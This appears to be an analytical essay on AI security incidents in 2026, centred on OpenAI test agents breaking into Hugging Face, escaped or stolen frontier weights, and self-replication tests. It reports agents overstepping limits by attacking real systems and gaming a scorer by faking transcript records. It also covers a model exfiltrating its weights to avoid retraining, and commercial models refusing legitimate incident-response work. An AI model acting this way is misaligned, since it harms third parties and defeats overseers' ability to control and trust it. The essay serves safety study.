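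On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them on the board. Early on Saturday, July 11, the same agent uploaded a rigged dataset that made a Hugging Face server reveal private data. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and that afternoon one of them got a server to run its commands. Less than 13 hours later, according to OpenAI, the agents had administrative control in several clusters of machines. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

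Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem on the attack, wrote for SANS, a security training organisation, that Hugging Face said nobody took user data. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later technical report, which describes an agent downloading a 731 MB private file from a user's account.

Around 01:30 UTC on July 12, many of the attacking agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process killed them, though they don't know why. Hugging Face ended the attack on July 13 by locking out the remaining agents. When it disclosed the attack on July 16, it still didn't know which model was responsible.

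The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own role only after the separate alarm on July 19 led its staff to search files that the agents had left behind. They found Hugging Face credentials and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI then realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. It announced this on July 21.

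### Which side had the better models

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on IM1, which OpenAI calls its "highly-persistent internal model", and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, the day after the message board appeared, introduced Sol as OpenAI's new flagship. Even the less capable of the two models was therefore at or very near the public frontier that week. OpenAI was also running Sol without the classifiers that block hacking requests from ordinary customers.

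IM1 was further ahead, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much. OpenAI (2026) first called it "even more capable" than Sol. The company later wrote that the two were comparable in scale and that it had trained IM1 for persistence and for working with other agents. IM1's lead may therefore have come more from persistence than from hacking skill. IM1 may not have been OpenAI's most capable model, since the company was already testing one from the family of Astra, its next flagship, so the attackers may have been slightly behind the frontier.

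IM1 agents carried out the main series of break-ins. A Sol agent reproduced one of the exploits and ran code on a Hugging Face server, but access controls blocked its attempts to go further. Sol agents produced about 10% of the transcripts that OpenAI selected for contact with the message board, but made up only about 5% of the attackers. They may have joined the attack less readily than IM1 agents, but both percentages are rough, and differences in when the agents ran could also explain the gap.

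Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but they refused because the work meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Hugging Face's staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. They ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware, which also kept the attack data in-house.

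GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models by some months, so the net gap favoured the attackers. The hosted models' refusals caused part of that gap. If those models had accepted the work, Hugging Face could have used one roughly as capable as Sol and would have been behind only IM1. The defender's lag, D, therefore has to refer to the best model a defender can use for the job, which may be much less capable than the best one on sale. Refusals did not limit the attackers, because OpenAI had switched off their safeguards.

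Hugging Face advised defenders to vet a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it. It did not argue that providers should drop their guardrails. The advice serves Hugging Face's business of hosting open models, but Lee recommends the same thing, and the refusals delayed the responders during the incident. A smaller organisation might find the advice hard to follow. One commenter under the disclosure asked whether a far smaller model would be enough for people without expensive hardware, and Hugging Face did not report trying one. After the attack, OpenAI gave Hugging Face vetted access to its models for defensive work.

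### Detection, containment and reconstruction

Hugging Face credits AI with detecting the attack. A language model sorts its security alerts, and a combination of those alerts revealed the break-in. Hugging Face does not name that model in its disclosure. Sherman (2026) writes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect the breach as well as to respond to it, but Hugging Face mentions GLM-5.2 only when describing the later analysis.

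Hugging Face probably detected the attack on Monday, July 13, since it wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had done so "earlier this week". By then the agents had been running code on its servers for nearly two days. Lee writes that the agents' early probing produced many weak signals, each too minor to be escalated to a person. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the attackers benefited from arriving at the weekend. A more capable model might have connected the signals sooner, but a lower alert threshold or better cover on Saturday might also have led to earlier detection.

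No published account credits a named model with containing the attack. OpenAI's first statement says Hugging Face's "security team and agents" stopped the activity but does not identify the agents. Hugging Face lists ordinary measures, such as fixing the flaws, rebuilding the affected machines and revoking credentials. These were enough to stop what was left of the attack. Some of the remaining attacking agents took the lockout for a maintenance problem or an overloaded service and decided to wait. The coordinators had stopped running more than a day earlier, so nobody knows whether the full group of agents would have found another way in.

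GLM-5.2's known contribution was helping to reconstruct the attack. Hugging Face used it to run analysis agents that went through more than 17,000 logged events to build a timeline, trace the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. A later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), groups about 17,600 actions into roughly 6,280 clusters. The attackers had encrypted many of their payloads, and Hugging Face deciphered most of them with open-weight models, mainly GLM-5.2.

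These results are impressive for a model less capable than the attackers, but the time saved is Hugging Face's own estimate, and the company reported no comparison with human analysts or a frontier model working on the same logs. The hours of analysis also produced only a first account. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates the full account to July 27, eleven days after the disclosure.

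The task also suited a weaker model. The log did not change while GLM-5.2 read it, and the staff could repeat any analysis that seemed wrong. They could also compare the recovered actions with records from Hugging Face's own platform. A defender trying to expel an active intruder has less time to check the model's work and may not get a second attempt.

The reconstruction still left important questions open. On July 16, Hugging Face could not say whether the attacker was a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. The evidence also contained agents' rambling notes and pieces of benchmark code that looked like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. According to Lee, the team could not tell this code from real rootkits, so it rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Rebuilding works whether or not the defender's model has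 analyzed the attack correctly, but some of the machines may not have needed it.

OpenAI had the agents' full transcripts, control of the machines they ran on, and better models than Hugging Face, but it did not learn of the attack until about a week later. It had monitors for its models' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. Still, the earlier alerts had already given its staff several chances to stop the tests, none of which required a more capable model.

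### Reading the evidence with a model involved in the attack

Wijk and colleagues had far more to read than Hugging Face did. Over six days at OpenAI, they worked with about 1.2 million message board entries and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol and used roughly $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. They could not have covered this much in six days without AI, and they checked what they could by hand.

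The investigators caution in their report, as Cotra did in her interview, that Sol might have deceived them without their noticing. Sol agents had cooperated with others in activity they knew was out of bounds, and the investigators worried that reading transcripts full of collusion could make Sol more likely to collude again. They noticed no specific lies, but they found errors, some of which they had missed for a while. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, so its summaries may have been too charitable about deception and may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

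This weakens one of the report's more reassuring findings. Sol's scans found that the agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks but rarely about evading people. An overly charitable reader would produce the same result even if the agents had thought about evading people more often. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but they aren't independent of the company either.

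GLM-5.2 was less capable than Sol, so it was likely to make more mistakes as an investigator. Collusion with the attackers was a smaller worry, because no GLM-5.2 agents are known to have taken part in the attack and another company had trained it. However, Kim and colleagues found that models from different developers still share many errors, so this kind of independence has limits. The two investigators' accuracy can't be compared directly, because Hugging Face gave GLM-5.2 a log of actions, while Sol also read the agents' private reasoning.

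Having GLM-5.2 reread a random sample of the transcripts, and a person review any disagreements with Sol, would have been a useful check. It would not have caught anything both models missed, but a model with no part in the attack would have had a fair chance of finding something Sol had deliberately left out. OpenAI would have had to agree to this, and it was protective of the agents' raw reasoning, allowing the investigators to publish only thirty snippets of it.

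### An attacker that was not trying to beat the defenders

The agents' motives make the case less reassuring than Hugging Face's quick analysis suggests. Wijk and colleagues had Sol classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol classified 97 as seeking the scorer's code, information about the scorer or direct access to it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other attempts at the tasks. The agents took little account of Hugging Face's responders in their plans.

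The agents put a lot of work into deceiving the scorer. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command when they had run another, and about 7% of the transcripts contain at least one faked record of this kind. Every example the investigators found was a small test, but they could not rule out subtler fakes, which would be harder to find.

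An attacker that wanted to mislead Hugging Face could have used similar methods. The company reconstructed the attack partly from logs in a sandbox the agents had used, so the agents might have planted false records there for GLM-5.2 to read. Hugging Face's own platform records would have exposed some of the contradictions, but only where the two sets of records overlapped. A few agents did disguise what they were doing, for example by describing a malicious code change as temporary network diagnostics. This was much less than a campaign to corrupt the investigation, yet the responders still had trouble with evidence that was confusing by accident.

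The agents also limited the damage they did. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the technical timeline, noted that the agents ran every destructive command to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result (Fortune, 2026). This evidence comes from the victim and does not depend on Sol's reading of the transcripts. It also means that Hugging Face's defences were not the only reason the damage was limited. With the access they had gained, agents trying to cause damage could probably have done much more before Monday.

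GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand the attack only after the agents had taken private data and credentials. To prevent the attack, Hugging Face would have had to find the flaws in its systems before the agents did, and it might have had a better chance with a model as good as IM1. But fixing some of the weaknesses didn't require a frontier model. Users had left credentials exposed on the internet, and noze's summary of the technical timeline lists a single shared credential with full administrator rights.

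The attackers were also inefficient. Most of their 17,600 recorded actions failed, and they got in by trying until some worked. A defender can exploit that persistence without matching their capability. Lee recommends planting fake credentials, accounts and servers, because AI agents have trouble telling these from real ones. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a fake credential, so a single attempt is a much clearer sign of an attack than the weak signals Hugging Face missed over the weekend.

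## A frontier model whose weights have escaped or been stolen

A developer can shut down a misaligned model that runs on its own machines, but not a copy of the weights on somebody else's hardware. A copy could get there because a misaligned model exfiltrated itself or because a thief took the weights to misuse them. If the model was the best in existence when it was copied, the copy starts with no capability lag. After that, its weights stay the same while developers train successors.

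No developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed that a frontier model's weights have escaped or been stolen. In June, *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems beyond human control, reported that there were no confirmed incidents against which to check its methods. The July attack on Hugging Face and many smaller incidents followed. Those described in the Associated Press's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), such as a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police, involve agents acting outside their limits, not weights leaving a developer.

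The closest thing to a confirmed theft is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models on a large scale. Distillation transfers some of a model's abilities without taking its weights.

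The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a government that had stolen a frontier model would have good reason to keep quiet about it. OpenAI took about a week to learn what its own agents had done to Hugging Face, even though they were not especially trying to hide from people.

### How a copy ages

If the frontier advances steadily and an escaped or stolen frontier model does not improve, a defender whose models always lag the frontier by a fixed time will start out behind the stolen or escaped model and later overtake it. The defender catches up after a time equal to its lag. With a lag of six months, for example, the defender is six months behind on the day of the escape, three months behind after three months, level after six, and six months ahead after a year.

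The copy may also improve. Let r be its pace of improvement as a fraction of the frontier's. Its lag then grows by 1 − r months every month, and the net gap after t months is

G(t) = D − (1 − r)t

which reaches zero at

t = D / (1 − r)

| Defender's lag (D) | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 15 months | Never |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 30 months | Never |
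| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 60 months | Never |

Small differences in r matter most when r is high. For a defender with a lag of six months, raising r from 0 to 0.5 postpones the crossing by six months, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 postpones it by two and a half years. If r is above 1, the copy's lead over the defender grows.

Defenders also catch up with the copy at different times. The leading developer has almost no lag, so it matches the copy on the first day and passes it with its next successful model. A hospital whose security software uses a year-old model catches up after a year if the software company keeps updating the software, and never catches up if nobody does.

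How a halt in frontier training changes these dates depends on whether developers also stop releasing models. To match a copy that does not improve, the defender needs only the model that was at the frontier on the day of the escape, which already exists. If developers stop training but release their finished models on schedule, a defender with D = 6 still matches the copy at six months. If they also stop releasing models, the defender matches it later, by the length of the halt.

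A copy that improves gains more from a halt in training, because neither a rogue nor a thief has any reason to observe it. With D = 6 and r = 0.5, the defender catches up with the copy at month 12, using the model that reached the internal frontier at month 6. If every developer stops training from month 3 to month 6, that model arrives three months late, the copy improves in the meantime, and the defender doesn't catch up until month 18. Each month of a halt delays catching up by 1/(1 − r) months if the halt comes before developers have trained the model the defender needs. If training never resumed, the copy would reach the halted frontier at month 6 and would then be the most capable model in existence.

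So far, pauses have been much narrower than this. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in September 2026 after one got out of a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Mint's *Why OpenAI Is Blocking Its AI From Accessing The Internet* reports that OpenAI has since resumed training, but with no internet access until it has stronger safeguards. A pause at one company doesn't stop the frontier from advancing if its rivals keep training. Withholding a finished model could matter more. If somebody had stolen GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI shelved it, outside defenders would now be waiting for a rival to release an equally capable model.

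### What would keep a copy improving

The improvements that need the fewest resources don't change the weights. An AI agent runs inside a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and manages what it remembers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 describes two weeks of concentrated work on a harness that raised a leading model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. AISI's best harness also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unoptimised one used, which would especially help a rogue with little hardware. But most gains like these come early, and defenders can make them too. A better harness would probably give the copy a one-off boost without keeping r high for long.

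Changing the weights requires training, which costs much more. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and reports that it has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. At that rate, matching the frontier from scratch would cost about 12 times as much after two years.

A thief can improve a stolen model without training a new one from scratch, though. The report also says that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, including refining it for specific tasks. A modest operation might use these techniques to keep a stolen model close to the frontier in one skill, such as finding software flaws, while it falls behind in most others. For that skill, r could be 0.8 even if it were 0.2 overall, and a defender who looked only at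 general benchmarks would greatly underestimate how long it would take to catch up.

An escaped model that can do a researcher's job might design its own successor, but the developer has the same model, will soon have better ones, and has far more chips to test their ideas. Both sides would speed up, and r depends only on the ratio of their speeds. An escaped copy with a hundredth of the developer's compute could keep pace only if research needed very few large experiments. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress will accelerate dramatically before 2030 because AI speeds up AI research. Such an acceleration would leave most escaped copies behind sooner.

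An escaped system could also limit how far it falls behind by switching to a newer open-weight model once that model was better than its own. Its lag would then never exceed that of the best open release. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) mentions model substitution as one way for a rogue to run on cheaper hardware. A model that went rogue to preserve itself or its particular goals might not want to be replaced by a different model, but a human thief would have no such objection.

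### Scattered machines and state data centres

Where the copy runs explains much of the difference in r. Developers don't usually publish the size of their best models, so suppose one has 10 terabytes of weights. A common type of AI server has eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so just holding the weights would take 16 servers. Air and colleagues put the rent for two such chips at $5 to $8 an hour. At that price, the 16 servers would cost about $320 to $510 an hour, or $2.8 million to $4.5 million a year.

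One installation of that size can serve many agents at once, and a successful criminal group could probably afford it. A model that exfiltrated itself would have to earn or steal the money first, and Claude Opus 4.7 failed to earn any in the trial Wiblin described. Hijacked machines cost nothing, but their owners may notice and take them back.

Running the model on scattered servers may be feasible, because each server passes only a small amount of data to the next for every token. Training is harder, because the machines have to keep exchanging updates to the weights. A self-exfiltrated model on rented and hijacked hardware could therefore be as capable as when it left, for the tasks it can still run, but have an r close to zero.

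A state that stole the same weights could run them at full strength in its own data centres, with engineers to retrain them and no police to evade. It could also keep stealing the developer's ideas. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, says that such ideas are harder to protect than weights because they are spread around an organisation and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A thief who keeps obtaining the developer's latest methods can apply them to an old copy, which raises r without the expense of discovering them.

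State theft is also the case that security planners have studied most. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the security company Irregular, summarises a 2024 RAND report that Irregular's chief executive helped write. The report covers attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced nation states, lists 38 distinct ways to attack, and defines five levels of security. RAND concluded at the time that, if AI advanced rapidly, sufficient protection would require far more investment than developers were making.

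A state's gain from a single theft would still be temporary. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority*, an opinion column, cites expert estimates that Chinese AI is 7 to 10 months behind that of the US, and argues that the models most worth protecting are the unreleased ones. The estimates may be out of date, but they can illustrate the formula, with D as the thief's own lag. If China were eight months behind and stole the best American model, it would gain eight months at once. If the stolen model were not improved, China's own developers would match it eight months later. At r = 0.5, they would take 16 months.

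A government that steals a model to misuse it also gets any misalignment the developer failed to find. The government would probably know less about the model than the developer did, and might have no trusted monitor for it. The model could then start acting outside the government's control, with better hardware than it could have obtained by itself.

### Tests of survival outside

In 2024, METR described a threat model called rogue replication, in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. AI companies already had rules about autonomous replication but have since relaxed them. Air and colleagues recount that Anthropic's safety policy initially made this ability a trigger for stricter safeguards, reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases.

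METR has also shifted its attention to rogue deployments inside AI companies, the subject of its 2026 inspection. One likely reason is that an agent inside a company already has hardware, credentials and access to important work, so it could do serious harm with less ability than an agent that first has to steal its own weights and find somewhere to run them. Another is that an outlaw operation hiding its purchases would struggle to obtain even a few per cent of the world's AI chips, so it is hard to see how it could outgrow companies that buy them openly. Replication was also useful early on as something concrete to measure, even if it was not the most likely route to disaster.

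Models' measured ability to replicate has kept rising. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, divides replication into four parts: obtaining the weights, obtaining money or compute, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to them. The tests at AISI comprised 86 tasks in 20 families and simulated outside services where possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in nine when only the hardest variants were used.

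Ten attempts is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about half the time, and a rogue caught on its first failure would not get ten. Every model failed a simulated bank-style identity check, according to the blog post accompanying the study, AISI's *RepliBench*. Some models claimed to have finished tasks they had not started, and others refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, so the scores may also understate what the models could do. AISI designed the benchmark to show when a model is unable to replicate, and a model that passed every part separately might still fail to combine them.

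AISI's December 2025 report shows that the success rate across 11 of the 20 evaluations rose from below 5% for the best model of early 2023 to above 60% for two frontier models by summer 2025. AISI nevertheless judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. They did best on simplified versions of the early steps (obtaining compute and money) and struggled to install themselves and keep access. In practice, a model would have to complete all the steps in order without being noticed. If each of the four parts had an independent 60% chance of success, the whole sequence would succeed about 13% of the time, even if nobody tried to stop it.

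The experiment by Air and colleagues, published in May 2026 by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested several of those steps together. An agent started on one machine and had to break into a second, which ran a deliberately vulnerable website. It then had to copy a model and its harness there and start the copy. An attempt succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied the weights of the largest Qwen model instead.

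| Model | Working copy, excluding refusals | Working copy, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
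| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% to 81% within nine months. The progress was mostly in transferring and installing the model, one of the later steps at which AISI had found models weak in 2025. Better hacking contributed little, since Claude Opus 4 had already taken full control of the target in all 36 of its runs. It copied the weights in only eight of those runs, whereas Opus 4.6 copied them in 35 of 36.

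Qwen3.6-27B, a small open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre chip, matched GPT-5.4. The comparison is uncertain because GPT-5.4 had only 36 runs, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%, and the two models used different harnesses. The column that includes refusals also matters for a model acting on its own initiative, because a model that declines the task when asked may be less likely to attempt it unprompted.

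The team also showed that copies could make further copies. It gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a server in Canada, and within 2 hours 41 minutes successive copies were running in the US, Finland and India with no human help. Such chains are possible, but most attempts fail. In separate tests with the largest Qwen model, the success rates for the first, second and third links were 19%, 9% and 6%. If the links are independent and each copy gets one try, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three.

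The targets were easy, as Air and colleagues acknowledge. Each had one simple flaw, none had ordinary defences such as intrusion detection, and the agent knew which machine to attack. Every target also had suitable chips, which few servers on the internet have. But the team didn't tune its harnesses or train any model for the task, and it attributes many of the later failures to lack of working memory or transfers that ran out of time. A determined person could probably fix both problems. For a frontier model, the experiment's largest omission is the first step, getting its own weights past a developer's security. Some agents, sometimes including Opus 4.6, downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face, which wouldn't be possible for a model whose weights are secret.

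### Early growth or eventual containment

Air and colleagues argue that copies could spread faster than defenders can remove them. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while the median organisation took 10 days to detect a breach, according to a 2024 figure from the security company Mandiant. The comparison is less alarming than it looks, because the copies would run out of machines first. If every copy made another each hour, one copy would become 16.8 million within a day, and far fewer vulnerable servers have suitable chips. Air and colleagues expect the search for such servers to be the main bottleneck.

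Slow growth is the more serious possibility. A population of copies grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one lasting successor before somebody removes it. If removal takes ten days, one success every nine days is enough. The largest Qwen model would have to find one machine with two powerful chips and send it about 119 gigabytes, which takes 16 minutes at a gigabit per second. The hypothetical 10-terabyte frontier model would need 16 servers, and the transfer would take 22 hours at the same speed. Size therefore makes it harder for the models with the largest lead over defenders to spread.

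The number of copies that exist when the defender catches up depends on how fast they multiply. Starting from one copy, a population that doubles every month reaches 64 after six months, and one that doubles every two weeks reaches about 8,000. By then, an unimproved copy has no capability advantage over a defender with D = 6, but in the faster case the defender has about 8,000 installations to find.

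The case for containment is that a rogue AI becomes easier to detect as it grows. Its copies need power, chips, bandwidth and money, and using these on a large scale leaves traces. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 practitioners in security, intelligence and AI safety, think the most reliable place to look is the small number of cloud companies that handle most frontier reasoning. That works well for a rogue agent that relies on a hosted model, but less well for an escaped copy that runs its own weights on its own machines. They accept that outsiders see much less of a system that runs entirely locally, and they rate detecting unexpected replication as hard for outsiders and much easier for regulators with access to private data.

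A small rogue can avoid some of this scrutiny. Companies still rent out powerful servers with few identity checks, and people can buy chips on a rogue's behalf. Criminal networks and insurgencies often survive large efforts to eliminate them, and a rogue split into separate cells might too. Governments could therefore fail to remove every copy but still limit the rogue to a tiny share of the world's compute. If power depends on that share, as Barak believes, the surviving copies would be little more than a lasting nuisance.

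The main weakness of that reassurance is that a rogue could do harm before defenders catch up. The July agents went from a first foothold at Hugging Face to administrative control in less than 13 hours. Software that draws level with the rogue six months after an escape doesn't help a victim attacked in the first week. The disagreement is therefore largely about the kind of harm a rogue could do. Harm that takes a large workforce or years of accumulated influence gives defenders time to overtake the copy. But a short lead could be enough for a single destructive attack, and the rogue's small share of compute would protect people only if such an attack needed a lot of compute.

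There is little evidence that current models would try to escape unless something prompted them. Air and colleagues report that AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to take its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Human theft is therefore the more likely way for a frontier copy to get out in the near term, though models that pursue longer-term goals could change that.

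When a model escapes or is stolen, its developer still has the same model, which gives defenders an advantage that Hugging Face lacked in July. The developer can run the model against its own defences, study which flaws the model tends to find and which decoys fool it, and publish fixes for those flaws. These results would become less reliable as the copy's new owner retrained it. The developer could also give vetted defenders access to the model, so that they would lag almost no distance behind the copy and would not have to wait D months to catch up. To do this, the developer would first have to discover the theft and admit to it. If the model had escaped because it was misaligned, the defenders would also have to work with another copy of the system they were fighting.

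## A frontier model misused or out of bounds on its provider's servers

Someone who wants to misuse a frontier model doesn't need to steal it. They can open an account with its provider and send requests, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. A hosted model can also do harm without anyone misusing it, if an agent working on a legitimate task attacks systems its user never meant it to touch.

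Either way, the provider keeps some control. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, and it usually adds classifiers, separate filters that block dangerous requests and answers. It can also watch accounts for suspicious patterns and ban them. A misuser therefore starts with the public frontier and loses whatever these safeguards take away. If the best public model has a lag of L months, and the safeguards cost the attacker the equivalent of s months of hacking ability, the attacker's lag is

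A = L + s

An attacker who gets around the safeguards brings s close to zero, as does a tester who switches them off. If the model being tested is unreleased, its lag is also shorter than L.

### A state group with customer accounts

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes what a capable misuser can do with a hosted model. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

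The operators chose the targets and built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The framework used Claude to split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and gave them to other instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for real security firms and told Claude it was helping with defensive testing.

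Claude then mapped networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials on other systems and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The humans approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In its examples, Claude worked for one to four hours on a break-in, with two to ten minutes of human work, and for two to six hours on a database theft, with five to twenty minutes of human work. The human share of the time in those examples is about 3% to 5%. Anthropic puts the human share of the effort at 10% to 20% for the whole campaign, which also included setting up each operation.

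The group used ordinary open-source hacking tools, so Claude contributed labour and speed more than new techniques. Claude was also unreliable. It reported having credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but it was judging the models of 2025. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ten months later had no human operator to check their results.

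The safeguards slowed GTG-1002 down. It had to invent cover stories and hide the purpose of the attack from the instances carrying it out, and an agent that doesn't know the purpose of its work may do it less well. But the effect of the safeguards, s, was evidently small enough for the campaign to succeed against several targets.

Claude's part in the campaign ended because the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic does not say how long the group had been active before it was detected. There were also signs that the group had handed its access to some networks to other teams. Banning the accounts would not remove that access or disable any backdoor Claude had installed.

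Misuse of hosted models continued after the bans. Malpedia's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a catalogue entry on the case, lists a September 2026 misuse report from Anthropic with 37 codes of the kind Anthropic gives to groups it tracks.

### Agents that exceeded their tasks

When a hosted model went out of bounds by itself, the users were mostly testers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), AISI's *Incident Report* and Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describe such incidents. In the last, the tester was Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, and the target was Epoch AI.

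| Tester | Models | Target | Safeguards | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased research model | Three organisations, all breached | Classifiers and monitoring off, safety training on | Anthropic, when it reviewed old transcripts in July |
| AISI, July 2026 | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | An open-source project and other people | Classifiers off | AISI's security team, from unusual network traffic |
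| Trajectory Labs, October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon, according to Trajectory Labs | Epoch AI's website | The standard safeguards for software customers on | Epoch AI during the attack, and Trajectory Labs from transcripts |

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation. The prompt described the test as a simulation with no internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. Claude treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

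The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, taking credentials and accessing several hundred rows of live data. In all four of its runs, it recognised at some point in its written reasoning that the company was real, but this never made it stop. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. It had reasoned early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but later concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the date on the machines was 2026. The research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three isolated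 incidents can't establish this.

The two victims that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins. The earliest incident that Anthropic's review found dated from April, but the review missed an earlier case. ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*, an Israeli news report that relays Reuters, says an early version of Claude broke into outside systems in January and Anthropic discovered this only in August. A provider can read everything a hosted model does, but this case still went unnoticed for seven months.

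AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with Sol. In the most serious sequence, a Mythos agent researched the maintainers of an open-source project, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Agents also left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing platform GitHub, which later agents found and used. Because the runs influenced one another, nine in 43 is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would take unsanctioned actions elsewhere.

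AISI had allowed internet access to see what the models could do. The behaviour began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when data left its systems through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. It would have taken longer to notice if the agent had used a less conspicuous route.

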